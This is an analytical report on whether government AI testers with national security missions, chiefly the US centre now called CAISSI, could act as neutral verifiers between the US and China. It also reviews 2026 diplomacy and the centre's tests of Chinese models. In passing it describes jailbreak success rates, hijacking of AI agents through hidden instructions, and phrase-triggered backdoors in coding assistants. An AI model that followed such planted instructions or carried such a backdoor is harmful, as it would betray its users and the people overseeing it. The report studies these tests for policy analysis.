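# Whether government AI evaluators with national security missions can serve as neutral international verifiers

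## Government AI testing and what a neutral verifier must do

A government AI evaluator is a state body that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, weak safeguards and security flaws. Examples are the UK AI Security Institute and the testing centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (the US centre), which began as the US AI Safety Institute and now has national security work in its mandate. In a capability test, staff measure how much a model would help someone do something harmful, such as break into a company's network or culture a pathogen. They give the model tasks, often with software tools and many attempts, and compare the results with what people manage unaided. In a safeguard test, they look for prompts that get past the model's refusals. Security tests cover attacks on the model and the systems around it, such as hidden text on a web page that hijacks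 an AI agent. Evaluators do much of this work by arrangement with the company that built the model, and they usually share the results with that company and their own government.

Verification, unlike testing, means checking whether a party to an agreement is doing what it promised, in a way the other parties can rely on. An evaluator can establish that a model gives useful instructions for weaponising a virus, but a verifier has to establish whether a government broke a promise about such models, and a rival government has to believe the answer. The verifier must therefore find out whether the tested model is the one the company actually runs, and whether the developer trained a second, stronger model and declared only the first. Ordinary testing can ignore these questions, and even a flawless test would not answer them.

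Governments that wanted to check compliance with an agreement on AI would probably look first to their own AI evaluators, which already have the staff and the methods. But many of these evaluators also serve national security by assessing rivals' models, working with intelligence agencies and sharing results with allies. Whether the United States and China could accept them as verifiers depends partly on what "neutral" means, and people use the word to mean several different things.

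### Independence, impartiality, neutrality and acceptability

A verifier is independent if it takes no instructions from any government or company. It is impartial if it judges every party by the same standard, whatever its own interests. Neutrality is stricter than impartiality because it requires the verifier to have no stake in which party a finding favours. A verifier is acceptable if each party is willing to admit it and act on its findings.

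Suppose countries A and B agree not to release models above a certain level of hacking skill, and A's national laboratory offers to do the testing. The laboratory is independent, because a law forbids ministers to direct its findings. It is impartial, because its staff run the same tests with the same effort on both countries' models. But it is not neutral, because A pays for it and A's companies gain customers whenever one of B's models fails. It is also not acceptable to B, which refuses to let the staff in because it has no way to watch them work.

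Serving military officers from A could replace the laboratory and inspect B, while B's officers inspect A under the same rules (reciprocal inspection). These officers are neither independent nor neutral, because they take orders and would be pleased to catch the other side cheating. B might still admit them because it gets identical rights in return.

So acceptability does not simply follow from the other three properties, and a reform that supplies one of them may do little for the rest. A legislature can create independence by statute. Impartiality depends on conduct, which outsiders can assess only if they can see the tester's methods and compare how it treated each side. Neutrality depends on interests, and no statute removes a country's interest in the outcome of an agreement it is party to. By this strict definition, a national evaluator probably cannot be neutral between its own country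 and a rival, however well its staff behave, so the practical question is whether it could still be acceptable.

### Access, measurement and judgement

A verifier gets access to what it must check, measures it, and judges whether the result counts as compliance. Favoring one side does a different kind of harm at each stage.

A verifier given access to a model could pass what it learns to its own government, which would harm the inspected country even if every finding were accurate. This risk is especially serious for AI because a model's weights (its trained parameters) are a file, and anyone who copies the file has the model. More limited access also carries risk, since a tester needs a list of prompts that defeat the model's safeguards to write a report, and an intelligence agency could use the same list to attack the model's users. Open-weight models are an exception because their developers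 publish the parameters, so a foreign evaluator can test them without anyone's consent. But this helps little with unreleased models, which a rival would have most reason to worry about.

A model's score depends on how many attempts the testers allow, which tools they supply, how skilfully they write the prompts and whether they train the model further to bring out a hidden ability. A tester who hopes for an alarming result will keep trying longer than one who hopes for a reassuring result. Even if both report their numbers truthfully, a reader of the final score would have trouble seeing the bias. An obvious check is to let the other side repeat the test on the same model with the same protocol. This is risky when the test itself is sensitive, and governments would not want to share a detailed exam on pathogen design.

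A verifier must still exercise judgement after everyone has the test results. An agreement might forbid models that give "substantial" help to a weapon-maker, and two governments can look at the same score and disagree about whether the help is substantial. They can also disagree about whether a breach was deliberate and how much doubt should count in the accused country's favour. Better equipment does not settle these questions, so a biased verifier can be careful about the facts and still rule against the same country every time.

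The tasks do not all have to go to one body, since a body that is unacceptable for one task could be tolerable for another. For example, a government might let a rival's specialists help design the tests but refuse them access to the model's weights, and leave the verdict to a commission on which both countries sit.

### How far to believe a partisan tester

A hypothetical example shows the harm partiality can do when a verifier judges whether a violation occurred. Its error rates are assumptions chosen to illustrate the mechanism. In the example, one country suspects another of a violation in 1,000 cases, and the suspicion is correct in 100 of them (10%).

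Suppose 100 of 1,000 cases involve a violation, and a neutral tester reports a violation in 90% of those cases and in 5% of the other 900. The tester makes 90 correct accusations and 45 false ones, so an accusation raises the chance of a violation from 10% to about 67%.

A partisan tester, hostile to the country under suspicion, reports a violation in 99% of cases where one occurred and in 50% of cases where none did. Among 100 violators and 900 countries that kept their word, it correctly accuses 99 and falsely accuses 450. Only 99 of its 549 accusations are true, so an accusation raises the probability of a violation from 10% to just 18%.

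| Tester | Reports a violation when there is one | Reports a violation when there is none | Chance of violation after an accusation | Chance of violation after a clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 90% | 5% | 67% | 1.2% |
| Hostile to the suspect | 99% | 50% | 18% | 0.2% |
| Friendly to the suspect | 50% | 1% | 85% | 5.3% |

The last column shows that the hostile tester's clearances, by contrast, are more reliable than the neutral tester's. The chance of a violation is 0.2% after the hostile tester clears a country, against 1.2% after the neutral tester does. The hostile tester was looking hard for grounds to accuse the country, so its failure to find any is good evidence of compliance. The friendly tester's clearances are worth less than the neutral tester's, and its accusations are worth more. A hostile tester's clearance and a friendly tester's accusation are both findings against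 interest, which are more believable because they are unwelcome to the body that reports them. A partisan evaluator can therefore still be a useful source, but its findings are weak evidence when they match its bias. For a hostile tester, those findings are accusations, which an agreement needs if it is to be enforced.

The table assumes that everyone knows which kind of tester they are dealing with, but rival governments usually disagree about that. If A believes its laboratory is neutral and B believes it is hostile, the same accusation leads A to put the chance of a violation at 67% and B to put it at 18%, and neither government is reasoning badly. A third country that thinks the two descriptions equally likely arrives at about 28%. Suspicion alone is enough to cause most of the drop from 67% to 18%, so an impartial laboratory still has to show that it is impartial.

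A biased tester also gives countries less reason to comply. Cheating raises a country's chance of being accused from 5% to 90% under the neutral tester, but only from 50% to 99% under the hostile one. Since the hostile tester would accuse even a fully compliant country half the time, some governments would conclude that they might as well cheat.

The calculation is limited because nobody knows the real error rates, and there is no record of past AI violations from which to estimate them. A tester's bias may also change with politics. A government that wants to embarrass a rival may want a trade deal months later, and its laboratory's clearance of that rival then loses its special value. A second accusation from the same tester adds little, because it may come from the same bias as the first. The calculation also assumes that others have only the tester's word to rely on. If the accused country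 or a third party can examine the evidence and rerun the test, it matters much less who ran it first.

### US-China diplomacy in 2026

No AI treaty has a verifier. Under the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, a binding treaty that opened for signature in 2024, parties report on themselves and can leave out national security activities. The United States and China have no AI treaty with each other, only a dialogue and a plan for a channel to report incidents, both from 2026.

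At a summit in Beijing in May, the US and Chinese delegations discussed guardrails against AI threats from third parties. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. The two governments may have started there because neither has to check up on the other to address a shared threat. They held an AI dialogue in September. They had already discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, but this was their first AI dialogue under the mechanism they use for trade consultations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The same round of consultations dealt with tariff reductions.

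President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month put the arrangement in writing. As the summit closed, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported that it had ended without a formal AI agreement. The two governments then published lists of outcomes. The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), puts AI seventh. Under it, the two sides would set up an AI dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, hold the next exchange in November 2026, and establish a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". ABC News's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the working-level contacts were important.

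The U.S. and Chinese governments use different terms for the subject of their dialogue. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to use that term. The Chinese list uses only "AI". The difference hardly matters for a dialogue, but a verifier would need one definition of what it was inspecting.

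The incident channel also lacks detail. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would call for its use or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes's *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that public statements did not reveal who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. However the two governments settle those points, the channel will not provide verification, because each government reports on itself and the other gains no access and measures nothing. A warning would be fairly credible, since few governments would invent an embarrassing accident of their own, but the absence of a warning would be very weak evidence that nothing had happened.

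In late September, a reporter asked Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun whether the bilateral dialogue with the United States would be a sufficient framework for global AI governance. Guo replied that China wants the UN to be the main channel and is willing to keep talking to the United States alongside it, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). He did not mention inspectors, but his answer suggests that Beijing would find a verifier with a UN mandate easier to accept than one that belonged to Washington or its allies.

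In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the United States and China expected to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest the two countries' diplomacy has come to the evaluators' own work. Shared methods would help each government interpret the other's results, but would not give either the right to test the other's models. Bessent also warned in the speech against illusions about the differences between the two countries, and President Donald Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails that might cause the United States to lose its lead.

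Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November, amid new US restrictions on advanced chips (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The two governments gave different accounts of what they settled on AI. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention this agreement. It reports that Xi urged both countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control.

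Even on the American account, a verifier would have trouble knowing what to check. In one sentence, Bessent referred to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions", which are very different promises. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. To check it, inspectors would have to see how each country's armed forces use AI in their chains of command, which is probably where either government would be least willing to admit the other's officials.

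It is unclear whether the November round of the AI dialogue took place. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting and AsiaOne's report of Bessent's remarks afterwards don't mention one, and no public report of a separate session seems to have appeared by early December. The officials may have met without announcing it, or they may have postponed the round. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

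## The US testing centre and its national security mandate

If the United States offered one of its own government bodies as a verifier, the obvious candidate would be the US centre, the federal government's main civilian office for testing AI models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The centre has been renamed twice since 2023, but its tasks changed with only one of the renamings.

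### From AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Commerce Department created the centre in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, at President Joe Biden's direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The institute worked to understand and define the risks of AI systems and gave guidance on reducing them (Nextgov/FCW, 2025, *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*). It drafted guidelines and worked with its British counterpart to test a model before release. It also did some security work, including experiments on hijacking AI agents that it published in January 2025.

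In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security", but he also gave the centre an explicit national security mandate. CAISI kept its voluntary testing agreements with developers, but Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. He also told it to assess adversaries' AI, look for hidden dangers in it, and work with the defence department and the intelligence community. The centre was also to help industry write voluntary standards and represent US interests abroad.

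An executive order of 29 September 2026 replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (SI) across the executive branch, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The centre then took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its current mandate, on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, has the same six tasks as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI" and without the name of one NIST laboratory. The order applies the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence to the new term, as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reported.

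### What a rival state would fear

Under the first security line of its mandate, the centre leads evaluations of "U.S. and adversary SI systems", the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition. In slides from March, NIST (2026) listed the centre's focus areas, including tracking strategic competition with China, protecting American AI from adversaries and helping American AI spread abroad. A Chinese developer that submitted an unreleased model would therefore give its country's main competitor an early measurement of the developer's progress.

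The measurement could also affect trade. Lutnick said in his statement that the centre would coordinate regularly with other Commerce bureaus, including the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. Beijing might reasonably worry that a strong test result would be used to argue for tighter limits on chip exports. It would then have a reason to submit a weaker model than its best, a possibility that a verifier needs to rule out.

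The next line covers security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" from adversaries' systems, including backdoors. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. For example, a coding assistant might write safe code until it sees a certain phrase and then start inserting flaws. Testers can find a backdoor, but they can hardly ever prove that a model has none, because they cannot try every input. A tester who wanted to keep a rival under suspicion could therefore truthfully say that its model might still contain one.

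Malign influence is even harder to judge neutrally. NIST's slides cite a White House recommendation to evaluate Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". Whatever the merits of that research, Beijing is unlikely to accept a verifier that treats agreement with China's official positions as a defect.

This line of the mandate applies only to adversaries' systems, though the centre also attacks American models. It has built an automated system that generates attacks on AI agents, keeps and refines the ones that work, and measures how much effort it takes to exploit each model. Using one method on both countries' models is some evidence that the centre is impartial. But the method produces working attacks, and a rival would have to trust the centre not to pass them to American spies.

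The mandate's line on coordination makes that trust difficult. It directs the centre to work with the defence department, the intelligence community and other agencies to develop test methods and "conduct evaluations and assessments". The centre does this partly through a taskforce it chairs, TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). The members listed in March included the defence department and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes. One of the taskforce's goals is to distribute findings to national security agencies "for use in their mission space".

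National security agencies can also take part in the centre's testing. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators from across government could take part, and the agreements supported testing in classified environments. An American company may find this reassuring because the same agencies help to defend it, but a Chinese company would be giving access to its model to people whose job is to spy on its government.

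The NSA also uses AI for its own operations. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026), citing The New York Times, reported that the agency was experimenting with Anthropic's Mythos, a model with advanced hacking skills, to evaluate how well it could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. None of this shows that the centre has misused a test, but a rival deciding whether to admit it would consider who could receive the results.

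### Executive Order 14409

In May 2026, spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should evaluate models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, gave the main new tasks to security agencies. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not name the centre. Its testing section mentions Commerce only as a department to consult, through NIST's director.

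The table lists the order's testing tasks alongside the one the centre already had under its own mandate. CISA is the civilian cybersecurity agency.

| Task | Who leads it | Part for NIST or the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Build classified benchmarks of models' hacking ability | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | The leaders consult NIST's director |
| Decide which models are "covered frontier models" | The NSA's director | None named |
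| Design a voluntary scheme for early government access | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | The leaders consult NIST's director |
| Run unclassified tests of cyber, biological and chemical risks | The centre | Leads |

A "covered frontier model" is one whose hacking ability passes a threshold that the order leaves the agencies to set. Under the voluntary scheme, a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Under the order, this section cannot be used to create a compulsory licence for new models. The order's benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities, so it does not move the centre's biological and chemical testing elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the order left some technical roles unclear, including who would develop the benchmarks.

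Developers can decline to hand over a model, but they cannot refuse the label. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) reported an objection from Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, that the NSA decides through "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". If American companies cannot examine the test, Chinese officials have no reason to expect that they could.

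The order does not require the government to publish the access scheme's rules, and in early August the White House was planning to keep them private, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Defense One reported that the White House had also told developers the programme would exclude open-weight models. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so much of the government's public testing of Chinese AI is left to the centre, while the NSA concentrates on closed American models.

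### The halt on publication

A week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised the Journal's account, which relied on unnamed sources. The instruction came as concern grew that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The centre was expected to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

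On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios. He asked them to let the centre continue its work alongside other agencies and, "to the extent possible", publish its research (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He was the only senator to sign the letter, which also called the NSA's expertise critical and urged the NSA and the centre to work together.

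Budd argued that open findings help other researchers, but he also valued publication as a way to compete with China. He praised the centre for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones and for helping businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". A rival would generally welcome more openness, but it would be less pleased that the centre's defenders wanted the reports partly for competitive reasons.

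The centre later resumed publishing some reports. NIST's list of the centre's publications includes assessments of two Chinese models released after the halt, GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August, and a joint exercise with the British institute. Neither NIST nor the White House seems to have said who now approves publication. The June episode suggests White House officials can at least stop it.

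That power can distort the public record even if every scientist at the centre is honest. The neutral tester in the earlier example detects 90% of violations and wrongly reports one in 5% of innocent cases. Suppose it runs five separate tests on each suspect and an official publishes only the most damaging result. An innocent country then has a 23% chance of being publicly accused. An accusation raises the probability of a violation from 10% to only about 33%, compared with 67% when the tester runs one test and publishes whatever it finds. Real tests of one model would tend to share their errors, so the damage would probably be smaller, but readers could not tell how large it was without knowing which results had been withheld.

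### The NSA's lead in classified testing

Public reporting now suggests that the NSA leads classified testing. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wanted "access to all the models", though he did not say which companies had agreed. In December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them down. The administration has rejected or pulled back several models, according to VandeHei, who likened the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime".

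The centre still has a role in this work. When Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google made unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption, they told both the NSA and the centre. The administration then asked them to pause. One fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work. Those officials would not want Chinese inspectors near the same laboratories, so it would be hard for an agreement that relied on the NSA's access to offer Beijing equal rights.

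Policy coordination has moved in the same direction. The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump set up in the autumn to coordinate federal policy, has four leaders, none of them from the Commerce Department. They include Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael.

### The case for security expertise

There is a good argument for having intelligence specialists test AI. To judge whether a model gives serious help to hackers, a tester has to know what skilled hackers can already do and which steps they find hard, and much of that knowledge is secret. Defense One (2026) reported in May that Representative Jim Himes, a Connecticut Democrat, called the NSA the home of "our real computational brains" and said it would be "insane" not to give it the most capable hacking tools. VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skill and staff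 to attack-test the strongest models.

That last claim is probably too strong. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July that people widely regard the centre as having some of the best technical talent in Washington. But the centre had only about $15 million for the year, while tens of thousands of people work at the NSA's headquarters compound. In hacking particularly, the NSA must have much more experience.

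Keeping a test secret can also be useful. A public test on breaking into networks might teach attackers something, and developers could train their models on the questions. For a government that wants to protect its networks, a classified test by experts may well be the best one.

A rival government, however, cannot inspect the questions, so it cannot tell a demanding test from a rigged one, and the tester's skill makes a rigged test harder to detect. Expertise makes the results more credible only to readers who already trust the tester to report honestly. The argument therefore supports asking security specialists to help design tests, but it gives Beijing little reason to accept their findings.

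American findings could still persuade others when they run against American interests. If the centre searched a Chinese model for backdoors and reported finding none, a third country would have good reason to take the result seriously. But the White House could block publication of such a report.

### Whether NIST's reputation carries over

The centre's other asset is that it belongs to NIST, which was founded in 1901. Laboratories and companies around the world rely on NIST's measurements and technical standards. Budd called NIST's AI team a "trusted resource", but he meant trusted by American AI companies. Their trust is weak evidence of how Beijing would see the centre, because those companies are under the same government as the centre and benefit from its protection.

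NIST earned much of its reputation with work that outsiders can check. Another laboratory can repeat a measurement, and a cryptographer in any country can look for flaws in a published standard. In 2006 NIST issued a standard that included Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers that the NSA had promoted. Cryptographers soon pointed out that it could contain a backdoor. After documents leaked by Edward Snowden strengthened the suspicion in 2013, NIST advised against using the method and then moved to drop it. A foreign government could be reassured that outsiders spotted the problem, but it would also remember that the NSA had influence at NIST.

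Some of the centre's work still fits the older pattern. It has published draft guidelines meant to make AI evaluations valid and reproducible, and released code for testing whether attackers can hijack AI agents. It is also taking public comments until February 2027 on how to measure how much AI helps people with a task. Chinese scientists can read this material, run the code and object to the methods without trusting anyone at NIST. They might still resist adopting it as a common standard, since the centre's mandate includes ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards.

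The centre's reputation is not enough for a rival to trust it to hold an unreleased model or to rule on whether that rival broke an agreement. In both cases the rival would depend on conduct it could not see, and politicians have shown that they can easily intervene. Transformer reported that in April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because of its hostility to his former employer, Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, leaving NIST's director, Arvind Raman, to oversee the centre, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

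Congress could give the centre some of the independence it lacks by establishing it in law. A bill before the House Science Committee (2026) in June would have created a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST. Transformer reported that the legislation would put the centre's existing work on a statutory footing and raise its funding to $20 million. It would also commission a study of moving the centre out of NIST, and some lawmakers have considered moving it to the departments of Energy, State or War. But the legislation would largely preserve the centre's present functions, including the assessment of adversaries, and a move to the Department of War would end its civilian status, the one feature a rival might find reassuring.

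## US government assessments of Chinese AI models

The US centre has published assessments of Chinese AI models since September 2025, as its mandate requires, and they are the best public evidence of how it treats a rival. The assessments described here carry its previous name, CAISI. Each covers an open-weight model, except one that covers a model whose developer had promised to publish the weights within days. Anyone who doubts the results can therefore test the same models.

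### How the centre tests a Chinese model

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the method in most detail. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. The centre's staff downloaded the model from Hugging Face, a site where developers share weights, and ran it on the centre's own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's online service, so Z.ai could not see the questions or substitute a better-behaved model. To check their set-up, the staff reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two public benchmarks. For the mathematics tests, they also used a prompt from Z.ai, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. A tester who wanted GLM-5.2 to look weak could have omitted the prompt without many readers noticing.

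The centre uses both public benchmarks, whose questions may be in a model's training data, and private ones, which outsiders cannot run. One private benchmark, PortBench, requires a model to rewrite a working program in another programming language.

The centre combines the scores using item response theory, a statistical method from psychological testing. The method estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, based on which tasks each model solved. The chance that a model solves a task is 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)), which is 50% when ability equals difficulty and rises with ability.

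The centre rates models' ability on a scale like the one used in chess, where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. In May 2026 it gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 800. GPT-5.5 would have a 93% chance (odds of about 14 to 1) of solving a task that V4 had an even chance of solving.

The centre then plots the scores against release dates to estimate how many months Chinese models trail American ones. A single scale works well if models that do better on one kind of task also do better on the others. If a model is strong at mathematics but weak at hacking, its score depends on how much of each the tests contain.

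### The 2025 reports on DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking

The first report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, came out on 30 September 2025. The centre ran 19 benchmarks on three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). V3.1 was the strongest DeepSeek model, but the best American model beat it on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more of the software engineering and hacking tasks. One American model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance.

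DeepSeek did much worse on security. The centre tried to hijack AI agents with malicious instructions. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow them than agents built on American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. When testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's refusals), R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

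The centre also reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. The underlying rates are less dramatic than the ratio. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that V3.1 matched Party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese answers.

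In December CAISI reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI, and judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release, though behind the leading American ones. Kimi solved 40% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%. On advanced high-school mathematics problems, Kimi scored 93.1%, slightly above GPT-5's 91.8%.

### DeepSeek V4: two months behind or eight

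DeepSeek's own data suggested that V4, released in April 2026, was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI (2026) found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

| Benchmark | Subject | Public? | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | Yes | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| FrontierScience | Science | Yes | 79% | 72% | 74% |
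| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | Yes | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | Yes | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | Yes | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | Yes | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | Yes | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from a sample of tasks) |
| PortBench | Software | No | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | Abstract reasoning | No | 79% | 63% | 46% |

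On the first six benchmarks, the centre's own figures give V4 an average of 88% and Opus 4.6 an average of 87%, which roughly matches DeepSeek's claim. On the last three, V4 averages 41% and Opus 4.6 averages 56%, so nearly all of the extra lag comes from those three benchmarks.

The three benchmarks where V4 does worst carry half the total weight in the centre's scoring. The centre weights five subjects equally and divides each subject's weight among its benchmarks. Hacking and abstract reasoning have one benchmark each in the table, so each of those benchmarks carries a fifth of the total, and PortBench carries a tenth. The three mathematics benchmarks together carry a fifth.

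The centre could have reached this result without rigging it. V4's developer may have trained it on public questions, which would make the private tests the better guide. The mathematics tests are also too easy to separate models that score above 90%. Or V4 may be good at science and mathematics but weaker at hacking and unfamiliar puzzles, so the size of the gap would depend on which skills the reader cares about. "About eight months" is a fair summary for someone who cares equally about the centre's five subjects, but unlike V4's score on a particular test, it depends on how those subjects are weighted.

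DeepSeek also had a reason to choose benchmarks that flattered its model. The centre states that it committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results, which is the right precaution, but it provided no dated copy that an outsider could check. By July it had also dropped the abstract reasoning benchmark from its table and added a new one for hacking. There may have been good scientific reasons for these changes, but they make the gaps in different reports harder to compare.

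### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

The centre found GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. In hacking it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was about four months older. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The centre agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but measured it well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Its disagreement with the developer again rested largely on a private benchmark.

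CAISI (2026) described GLM-5.2's safeguards and security as "mixed". The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but none of ten tasks that involved building working exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

A week after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, the centre and the UK AI Security Institute published a joint assessment of the model's hacking skills, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can exploit known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 did not gain the ability to run arbitrary code on the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest American models did so in 20 on average.

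The two institutes also tested K3 on a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The exercise was easier than a real attack because the network had no defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

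This assessment is less thorough than the one of GLM-5.2. K3's weights were not yet public, and the testers ran only some of their hacking tests because of how the model was hosted. K3's overall hacking score is based on ExploitBench alone, while other models' scores use several benchmarks. The testers disclosed this and gave K3 a wider margin of error. Gordon (2026) reported in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* that Moonshot had claimed K3 performed "competitively" with Anthropic's Fable 5, a broader claim that a test of hacking skill cannot settle.

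### What an outsider can check

Scores on public benchmarks are the easiest to check. A laboratory in Shanghai could download GLM-5.2, run ExploitBench and compare its result with the centre's. It should expect a small difference, because the centre's own score for GLM-5.2 was 21% in one report and 24% in the next.

A Chinese laboratory could check its own model's scores but not those of the American models. For the ability tests, the centre used versions of closed American models that the public cannot get, with some safeguards switched off so that refusals would not lower their scores. If the laboratory ran the same tasks on the public versions, it would probably see more refusals and lower American scores. In the K3 assessment, it would not know which American models to test, because the headline comparison does not name them. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack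 ability, study shows*, noted that the models were unnamed when reporting that they averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench.

Commercial firms also test both countries' models. Park (2026), in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격*, reported that in October Artificial Analysis placed a newer Moonshot model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, three points behind the best American model on its general index and ranked DeepSeek second in the world on its cybersecurity test. These results do not contradict the centre's, because the models are newer and the tests differ, but they suggest that the performance gaps in the centre's published reports go out of date quickly.

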